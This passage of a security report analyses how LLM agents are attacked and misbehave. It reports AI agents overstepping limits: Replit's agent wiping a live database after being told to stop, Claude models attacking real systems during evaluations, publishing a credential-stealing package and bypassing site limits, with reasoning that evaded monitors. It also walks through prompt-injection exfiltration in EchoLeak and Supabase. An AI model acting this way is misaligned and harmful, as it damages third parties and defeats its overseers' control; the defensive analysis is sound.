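The records give this objection some support. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories that mention LLM-related components, published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new types of coding mistake, and the most common label was code injection. Some flaws in AI software can also be exploited without a model. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) describes search filters in Spring AI, a Java framework, that did not properly escape the text placed in them. As in Semantic Kernel, an attacker could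 change a filter's meaning, but this affected only applications that passed user input directly to the filter.

Shifat and colleagues nevertheless argue that the labels are incomplete, because a label such as code injection describes the defect in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. In their example, a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that adds language models to text-processing software, is labelled correctly, but the label doesn't record that the attack passes through prompt templates and model-generated text. Someone who reads only the label could conclude that checking users' input is enough.

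The objection is strongest for the hotel search, where the defect is ordinary and so is the best fix, which is to compare two cities without generating any code. But a company deciding how urgently to install that fix needs to know whether its agent reads text written by strangers, because that determines who can attack it.

The objection is weaker for the database assistant, because a rule against giving untrusted text to an interpreter would rule out the product. Whether the assistant's flaw is new then depends heavily on the alternative. It is new compared with a page of prepared reports that each run a parameterised query. An analyst who writes SQL by hand may have the same access to the database, and a stranger could try to mislead the analyst too, but an analyst who finds a command in a delivery note is unlikely to run it.

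## Excessive privilege exercised through a model

A well-formed tool call that contains no injected code can still do harm, because the program that carries it out may have rights that whoever made the request lacks. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a term that comes from an incident at Tymshare, an American company that sold time on its computers. The programmer Norm Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after it happened.

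### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler stored in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so its programmers made the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

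Tymshare kept its billing records in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write to SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered several checks the compiler could have made and found none satisfactory. The compiler couldn't refuse files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the programmers gave the compiler its licence.

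Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify which one a request relied on. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

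### A deputy that any text can address

Only people with access to Tymshare's computers could send requests to the compiler, and the dangerous part of a request was a single file name. A language model with tools accepts requests in ordinary language and does not reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker without an account can make a request by getting an email, a review or a web page into the model's input.

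At Tymshare, the customer misused the company's rights, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the victim is usually the person using the assistant, whose rights a third party misuses. Capabilities alone don't solve this. If a user gives an assistant a capability for their whole mailbox, a stranger's email can make the assistant misuse it.

Hardy's remark about the licence also applies to assistants. An assistant that only summarises documents may be harmless until someone connects it to a new tool.

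OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets an application take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. It lists three causes:

- Excessive functionality: the tools can do more than the job requires. For example, a tool chosen for reading documents can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: the tools' accounts have more rights than the job requires, such as a database login that can change records when the assistant only needs to read them.
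- Excessive autonomy: the application takes high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Any one of three changes would prevent this: a plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send". Different people usually control these safeguards. The developer chooses the plugin, whoever runs the mail system issues the login, and the product's designer decides when to ask for approval.

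Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications, for which OWASP (2026) tested its members' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said in the announcement that expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Prompt injection, still first on the list, would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones become public. It is also possible that incident reports usually describe what an agent did, which people can see, and not the text that prompted it.

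### Functionality: a file helper the model could call

Semantic Kernel, the Microsoft framework behind the hotel agent, includes a plugin that lets an agent run Python code. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own files, so it can't access the computer that hosts the agent. The plugin's helper functions, which move files into and out of the sandbox, run on the host.

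In the framework's .NET version, the developers had accidentally put a label on the download helper that advertised it to the model as a tool. The helper takes a path that determines where on the host it saves the file, and it accepted any path. With the label in place, the model chose the path. Microsoft described how an attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-25592, through prompt injection:

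1. The injected text makes the agent run code that creates a malicious script inside the sandbox, where the script is harmless.
2. It then makes the agent call the download helper, with the host's Windows Startup folder as the destination.
3. Windows runs the script the next time someone signs in.

The argument in the second step was an ordinary file path, so checking the model's output for code, as the hotel agent's framework did, would not have helped. A program outside the sandbox fetched the script and put it where Windows would run it, so the sandbox did not fail.

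Version 1.71.0 removed the label, so only the developer's own code can now call the download helper. Microsoft also added a check that limits downloads to permitted folders. As with Hardy's compiler, the helper was acceptable while a trusted party chose the path. By the replacement test the flaw is new, because an attacker has no path to influence in an ordinary program that always saves to the same folder. One misplaced label caused the danger here. A developer could create the same danger in an ordinary program by letting website visitors choose where the server saves its files, but few would do that on purpose.

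In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload helper accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could copy sensitive files into the sandbox, including SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Microsoft added path checks for uploads too, but made them opt-in, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Developers who don't know about the checks go without them.

### Permissions: an administrator key and a support ticket

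Supabase hosts databases for app developers. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, lets a coding assistant query a developer's database. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an app's customer could exploit this access to read private data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted and analysed the demonstration.

Pomerium, which sells access-control software, described who can do what in the support desk database used for the demonstration. A customer can create only their own tickets and messages. A human support agent can read and answer tickets but can't open sensitive tables. The developer's coding assistant, Cursor, connects with an administrator key that is exempt from row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows each user can see.

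The attack starts when a customer files a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant to read a table of access tokens for other services and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer later asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the assistant reads the instructions and may carry them out. The customer can then open the ticket and read the tokens.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. General Analysis had written that the administrator key bypasses it entirely. Both statements can be true, because the database enforced its rules and those rules exempt the key. Supabase acknowledged that the server had been running with higher privileges. The assurance about row-level security therefore means little in this case, since the rules existed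 to keep customers away from the tokens and the assistant fetched the tokens on a customer's instructions.

The human support agent could safely read the same ticket because they had no access to the tokens. The developer had the administrator key before the assistant existed, but would have been very unlikely to obey a customer's request to publish the company's tokens. The flaw is therefore new compared with both a developer reading tickets by hand and an ordinary script that lists them, since the script would only print the message.

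Supabase first disputed the set-up, which no security team would approve. It then accepted that many people now build apps alone with AI tools and work directly on the live database. It had tried adding warnings to query results that told the model not to follow commands in those results, but this only reduced the risk.

Supabase now recommends a read-only mode, which would have stopped this version of the attack because the assistant couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. But the assistant could still have read them, and if it also has a tool that fetches web pages, an attacker can use that tool to get them out.

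### Two hundred employees and one service account

An assistant that serves many people raises the question of whose rights it should use. Here is an illustrative example. A company has 200 support employees, and each can see 500 tickets that no other employee can see, for a total of 100,000. The company adds an assistant that finds and summarises tickets. The developer could make it use the rights of whoever is asking, but it is simpler to give it one service account that can see every ticket. OWASP lists this as an example of excessive permissions. The amount that one hijacked request can reach rises by a factor of

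100,000 / 500 = 200

If the harm is proportional to the number of tickets within reach, this is the factor h₁/h₀ in the amplification ratio.

The factor shrinks if the attacker can try many employees. Suppose the attacker sends a hostile message to all 200, and each message independently hijacks a request with probability q. With the employees' own rights, the expected number of exposed tickets is 200 × q × 500, or 100,000q. With the service account, a single success exposes everything, so the expected number is 100,000 × (1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰). Dividing the second by the first gives

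(1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰) / q

| Chance that each message works | Expected tickets exposed, employees' rights | Expected tickets exposed, service account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 18,100 | 181 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 86,600 | 87 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

The service account therefore makes the largest relative difference when the model is hard to fool. A developer who gives a model broader rights because it is more robust loses much of the benefit of that robustness. In the table, a model that resists 99.9% of attacks but uses the service account exposes more tickets than one that resists only 90% and uses the employees' rights.

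An attacker may also care more about a few valuable tickets than about the total. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 tickets, scattered at random, contain a password. An employee with access to 500 tickets has about a 5% chance of being able to read at least one of the 10, while the service account can read them all. Measured by the chance of exposing a password, one hijacked request is about 20 times as dangerous with the service account, compared with 200 times when measured by the number of tickets exposed.

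As with the shop's refund assistant, the logs don't record who authorised an action taken through a shared account. Michael Scott, head of security at the data security company Immuta, raised this problem in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*.

### Autonomy: acting without asking

The severity of a flaw can depend on whether the application asks before it acts, as it did in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the assistant never checked whether the click was real. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user had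 turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

This attack exploited a missing check on where a request came from, a long-known kind of complete mediation failure, and did not require fooling the model. The flaw mattered because the assistant already had access to the user's mail and documents, which the other extension may not have had.

Approval helps only if people pay attention to what they approve. Supabase recommends that developers manually approve every tool call, but warns that they will tire of doing so and that part of a request may not be visible on the screen. Vendors also have a reason to make agents ask less often, since constant questions make an agent less useful. Willison noted that Anthropic had changed the default on several subscription plans to "auto mode", in which its coding agent Claude Code interrupts the user less.

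### EchoLeak: the right permissions and an outgoing channel

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the model's input. Only employees can ask it questions, and it can read only what the employee asking can read, so it avoids the problem of the shared service account. It also couldn't send emails on its own. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could still steal data from it by sending one email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

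Itay Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions seem to address the employee and never mention AI. This wording got past Microsoft's detector for prompt injections.
2. The email is long and has many sections, each presented as a guide to an everyday topic, such as onboarding or leave, and each containing the attacker's instructions. Copilot retrieves relevant pieces of text, so this makes it more likely that an employee's ordinary question will bring up one of the sections.
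3. The instructions make the model choose the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed external links from its replies, but it missed a less common notation in which the address appears separately from the link.
5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information out.

Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved servers, which would have blocked the fifth step. However, one of these servers belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address supplied to it, so the researchers used it to pass the request on to their own server. The Teams server was a second confused deputy, because its approved status let it receive image requests from the page that the attacker's server couldn't. An online shop that allows images only from its own server has the same problem if that server forwards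 requests.

The email also asked its reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer left out the source of the instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that to the employee this looked like only a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. That is a slight overstatement, because only researchers carried out the attack. Willison (2025) saw it as an extension of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The earlier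 attack required the victim to click on a link, and EchoLeak's main advance was removing that step.

Copilot's permissions were appropriate for the employee but not for everyone whose text it read. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, a case similar to Hardy's compiler with its licence. The flaw is new compared with an ordinary email program, which has the same access to the mailbox but displays a stranger's message without acting on it.

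Giving an assistant its user's rights therefore limits the damage without preventing it. Scott of Immuta argues that companies should go further and trust agents less than the people they work for, giving them access only to what the current task needs. His company has a commercial interest in stricter access controls, but EchoLeak supports his argument, because someone who asked Copilot about the company's leave policy didn't need it to have access to a confidential project file.

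Researchers have since found similar leaks, including ShadowLeak, which they reported to OpenAI in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no sign of it on the victim's computer or network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence that criminals used it.

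Copilot had another such flaw in 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, login codes and company files. The Next Web reported that filters for malicious links were unlikely to stop it because the link went to a genuine microsoft.com address. The link contained instructions for the model, and the attack also relied on two classic web flaws. One let the attacker insert code into the page, and the other was server-side request forgery, the same weakness as in the video service that Microsoft's red team attacked. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, a year after it had fixed EchoLeak. SearchLeak was less convenient for an attacker than EchoLeak because it needed a click, but it shows how hard it is to close every outgoing channel in a large product.

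### AutoJack: a browser in the wrong place

A program's position in a network can also give it privileges. Many developer tools accept requests from localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself, without a password, because they assume that only the computer's owner can send them. Microsoft's AutoGen Studio was one of these. An agent that browses the web on the same computer makes that assumption false, because the pages it opens are written by strangers and can cause requests to localhost.

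In June 2026, Microsoft explained that AutoJack, its attack on the development version, combined three mistakes:

- The service that starts MCP servers accepted connections only from web pages that appeared to come from the computer itself. Microsoft says this stops a malicious page in the developer's own browser, but not one in a browser that an agent runs on the same computer.
- The login check skipped the service, because the programmers had intended the service to do its own check. It never did. A developer who turned on logins therefore protected the rest of the program but not this part.
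- The service took the command for starting an MCP server from the address of the request and ran it. It had no list of permitted programs, so the command could start anything.

The researchers tested the attack with a simple agent that summarises web pages. When the user asked for a summary of a malicious page, a script on the page connected to the service, which started the calculator with the developer's rights.

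Microsoft's explanation of the first mistake doesn't make clear why the malicious page passed the check, since a browser normally reports the website a page came from, whether a person or an agent is using the browser. The other two mistakes, missing authentication for a critical function and OS command injection, are easier to understand. Both are common and among the weaknesses that attackers exploit most.

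The model only opened a page at the user's request, and the script carried out the attack, so the attacker didn't have to write any instructions for the model. A program without a model that opened web pages on the developer's computer to make preview images would be just as vulnerable, so the ratio is about 1 for this form of the attack. As with the video service, the attacker exploited a program that opens untrusted material from a privileged position.

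An agent that chooses which pages to open can be easier for an attacker to reach than a preview program. Microsoft describes a version of the attack in which instructions in content the agent has already read lead it to the malicious page. The attacker then doesn't need to persuade the user to submit the address, and a comment on a legitimate news site may be enough to send the agent there.

### Willison's rule and its limits

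Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple rule for recognising dangerous combinations of tools. An attacker can steal data if an agent has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Prompt injection can leak private data to an attacker only if an agent can read that data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. An agent that reads private files but nothing from strangers gives an attacker no way to inject instructions, and one that reads only public web pages has nothing private to leak. If an agent reads both but can't send data out, an injection may distort its answers but can't deliver the data to the attacker. A rule against combining all three capabilities doesn't depend on how often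 a model resists injections, which varies greatly from test to test. A developer can apply it by listing an agent's tools.

The table applies the rule to the four main cases.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Outgoing channel | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel download helper | Not needed | Injected prompt | Not needed | Attacker's script runs on the host |
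| Supabase | Access tokens | Support ticket | New message in the ticket | Data theft |
| EchoLeak | Emails, files and chats | Email | Image address | Data theft |
| AutoJack | Not needed | Web page | Not needed | Attacker's command runs on the developer's computer |

Supabase and EchoLeak fit the rule, and removing any one element would have stopped them. The rule doesn't cover the other two attacks, in which the attacker gained control of a computer without needing private data or an outgoing channel. Willison presented it as a warning about data theft, so this gap isn't a mistake. But a developer who used it as a complete safety test would approve an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can write files anywhere on its host. The shop's refund assistant would also pass if it had no private data, even though a product review could make it pay out money. Such attacks need only an agent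 that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do serious harm.

The outgoing channel is also hard to recognise. Microsoft had tried to close these channels in Copilot by removing links and restricting images, but researchers still found a way through a Teams server. In the Supabase demonstration, the channel was the database, because the attacker could read what the assistant wrote there. A developer who looked only for tools that send emails or fetch web pages would have missed both.

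Often, nobody chooses the whole combination. Willison observed that most of these attacks depend on users installing several MCP servers that each supply part of it. The makers of a calendar tool and a web search tool can't know that someone will connect both to an assistant that also reads confidential files. Supabase's server was unusual in providing all three elements by itself. Willison has collected 30 posts under the label "lethal-trifecta", but he selected them for their relevance to the rule, so they don't show how often such combinations lead to attacks.

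Many of the most useful assistants also break the rule by design. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages, many of them from strangers, and send replies. Removing any of these abilities would mean giving up the product, so its developer can only narrow them, for example by letting the assistant reply only to the person who wrote the message. That restriction would stop an attacker's email from making the assistant send the inbox to a third address, but the attacker could still receive the inbox in the reply.

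## Agents that cross missing boundaries with no attacker involved

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. It may get stuck on a task for its authorized user, and the easiest way to continue may be to use access that nobody restricted.

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that missing checks stay hidden because honest users rarely try forbidden things, and ordinary code tries them even less often. Suppose the shop has a program that copies yesterday's orders into a test database every night. Its account can also delete the live orders, contrary to least privilege, but the program contains no delete command, so the extra right can go unused for ten years. If the copy fails, the program logs an error and stops. An agent with the same job and account reads the error and tries something else, perhaps changing a setting, looking for another password in the configuration files, or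 emptying a table and starting again. People use agents because agents keep trying, but one of those attempts may be something the account should never have been allowed to do.

The number of times this happens in a year is roughly

crossings = n × d × s

where n is the number of tasks, d is the share that reach a dead end, and s is the chance that the agent then takes the open path. With invented numbers, 10,000 tasks, a dead end in 2% of them and a 1% chance of taking the open path give two crossings a year and an 86% chance of at least one. For the copying program s is zero, so by the replacement test the flaw is new, although the excessive right is old.

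### A deleted database and a deleted account

The best-known case of data loss happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had spent more than a week building an application there and had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

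The missing boundary was between development and live use. The agent could reach the live database while working on the application, and the only restriction on what it did there was the wording of Lemkin's instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Programmers have also wiped live databases by mistake, but this agent, unlike a script, ran a command after Lemkin had told it to stop.

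Anthropic documented a smaller loss in much more detail in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its model Claude Opus 4.7 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked its website. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and called a function that deletes accounts. When Anthropic replayed the transcript and asked who had authorised this, the model acknowledged that nobody had and that it had probably deleted a real user's record.

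### Four intrusions during security tests

The Opus 4.7 case was one of four in which Claude models broke into strangers' systems, all during exercises built by the same outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on, and no prompt listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

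| Model | Further problems with the set-up | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website | Recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials inside the exercise opened a route to the internet | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Searched for it online and broke into another organisation's system |
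| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for giving up did not work | Tried to give up eight times, then broke into a stranger's machine |

Mythos 5 went furthest. A document in the exercise mentioned that an employee regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public package site. The model set out to publish a credential-stealing package under that name. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Anthropic thinks the 15 systems all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

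Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), because the models had been told they were in a simulation and had acted accordingly. It published this in July, before it had found the fourth incident. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognising a real company.

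The September assessment withdrew much of this. It still named the configuration error as the immediate cause, and Anthropic believed isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But it also blamed the models for recklessness in pursuing the task and for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence that a system was real in only about 1% of its actions. At one point the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, and then concluded that the internet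 around it was probably simulated. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given this reasoning, and about 50% when given only the actions and their results.

The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would have continued for about 180 actions on average.

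### Workarounds in ordinary tasks

People rarely ask an agent to attack a computer, so the September incidents are weak evidence of how often agents cross boundaries in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is closer to everyday work. It describes milder behaviour and judges the effects on the outside world minimal.

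Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to persistence, in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, and found an injection flaw there, which it used to run its calculations on the server. Any visitor could have exploited this ordinary flaw, but someone who only wanted a calculation would probably have given up or emailed the university.

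Other cases involved weaker barriers. In one test, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photo was taken and tried to use a local government's property map. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* explains that the model could not click on the map as a person would, so it used access tokens that the site sends to every visitor's browser to query the server directly. This gave it data that the public normally pays for. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had put on its own web tools, partly to prevent injection attacks. The limit applied only to the address the model typed, not the one it led to.

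Persistence doesn't explain all the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times. While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model also sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, so the missing rule explains this case better than persistence does. According to Search Engine Journal, the police system marked the tip as spam, and the department objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

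The US government took a harsher view than Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary quotes a White House statement calling the events "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Both descriptions can be true, since using a system without permission may do little damage.

Anthropic mostly repaired the configuration. It stopped running some tests, moved others offline, restricted its web tools and built software to block such behaviour. These were the quickest things to change, so changing them doesn't show that the company considered the models blameless.

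### Configuration or conduct

These cases can be read as configuration errors. Writing for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security fundamentals still decide how such cases end, and The Next Web concluded that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. A careless script can expose the same errors. An ordinary vulnerability scanner given the wrong address will attack a stranger's server, and one aimed at the fictional company's name could have reached the website that Opus 4.7 attacked.

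This comparison works less well for Mythos 5. A script does only what its author foresaw, and nobody would have written one that looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, open an email account and publish a package. The open internet connection was the same kind of mistake in both cases, but the model could do far more with it.

On the other reading, the model's persistence is itself a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs (21%) in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so accidental misconfiguration does not explain this result. A defender of the first reading could still argue that leaving a hacking agent online was poor design. That argument is harder to make for the OpenAI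 models that reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, because they escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

The formula for crossings helps to explain why the two sides talk past each other. Let m be 1 if the boundary is missing and 0 if it works:

harmful crossings = m × n × d × s

The result is zero if the boundary is closed or if the agent always stops at a dead end, so either side can show that its own factor was necessary. Configuration errors also raise d, the share of tasks that reach a dead end. The early version of Opus 4.6 kept going partly because it had no working way to quit, and the research model went looking for a machine that the test environment had shut down.

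No model can do harm through a closed path, so replaying an incident with the boundary in place shows only that m matters, unless researchers also count attempts to cross it. Anthropic counted attempts in simulated coding tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Differences this large between models facing similar obstacles are hard to explain by configuration.

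A second kind of replay leaves the boundary open and changes the information the model has or what it is allowed to do. The table shows Anthropic's main results.

| Change to the transcript | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real | Mythos 5 | Acted outside its environment about 45% of the time, as before |
| Added one line stating plainly that the server was live on the public internet | Mythos 5 | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays |
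| Reminded it of the permitted systems just before it acted | Mythos 5 | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Mythos 5 | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | Internal research model | Quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | Engaged with the target 23% of the time, down from 69% |

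The results partly support both readings. Clear rules and a way to quit changed the models' behaviour a great deal, and the people who set up the exercises had provided neither. But signs that the internet was real raised from about 11% to 88% the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote, as it committed to its plan, that its target might be real, and it still went ahead just as often. A reminder also lost more than half its effect in three turns, which makes it a weak boundary for an agent that works for hours.

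The third kind keeps the situation fixed and changes the model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved correctly believed their surroundings were fake. The ranking is less clear in replays of the real transcripts. Opus 5 never continued from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost always continued from the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours.

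Anthropic's training records provide the most direct evidence that the model matters. The company had early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It later trained a version with a wider set of these exercises, which had a median score for biased reasoning of 2, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. The same misconfiguration would therefore probably have been less dangerous with a differently trained model.

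These experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own products and most replays began from a transcript in which the model had already misbehaved. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to run its own investigation with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also compared its models only with one another, so the experiments don't show how much worse the models are than a conventional scanner in the same misconfigured exercise.

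We don't know how often agents cross missing boundaries during ordinary work. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a handful of workarounds came from a few thousand blocked tasks, which would be alarming for a company that runs agents all day, or from a hundred million, which would hardly matter. To measure the rate, a developer could give several models and a conventional script the same office tasks, make some of them impossible, leave one harmless but forbidden path open, and count how often each takes it.

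## What vulnerability records show

The cases so far attracted attention because they were striking, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Vulnerability records are a better basis for counting because researchers and vendors also publish them for flaws that nobody has exploited. Two 2026 studies used such records to examine the role of language models. Shifat and colleagues sorted records by weakness and risk, and Ma and colleagues identified the flaws that an attacker can exploit only through something the model does.

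### Old weaknesses in LLM software

GitHub publishes security advisories about packages, which are software that developers install from public registries and build into their own programs. An advisory gives the affected versions, the severity and usually a CWE label, but it has no field for whether a language model was involved. Shifat and colleagues therefore searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "claude", "langchain" and "model context protocol", and found 295.

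A keyword search also finds software that has little to do with language models. The researchers read the documentation of all 133 affected packages and judged whether each would still have a purpose without its LLM features. They found that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, would not. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, work without a model but are common in LLM applications. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had only a weak connection to LLMs.

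The 295 advisories carried 99 different CWE labels. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Deserialization turns stored data back into program objects, and if a program does this carelessly, a malicious file can run code as it loads. OS command injection and cross-site scripting had 19 each, and path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder, had 18. All of these weaknesses predate language models, and the researchers found no new type of coding mistake.

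The mix of weaknesses in LLM software does differ from that in software in general. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* ranks code injection tenth, and its top ten also includes several memory errors, which are missing from the ten most common weaknesses in LLM software. Part of the reason is that nearly nine in ten of the advisories concern Python or JavaScript packages, and both languages manage memory automatically.

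### Combinations of risks

To see how attackers reach these flaws, Shifat and colleagues drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups of packages. Two researchers independently assigned each advisory one or more of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The results in the table add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories received more than one label.

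| Risk | Meaning | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or software components | 44 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more power than its task needs | 20 |
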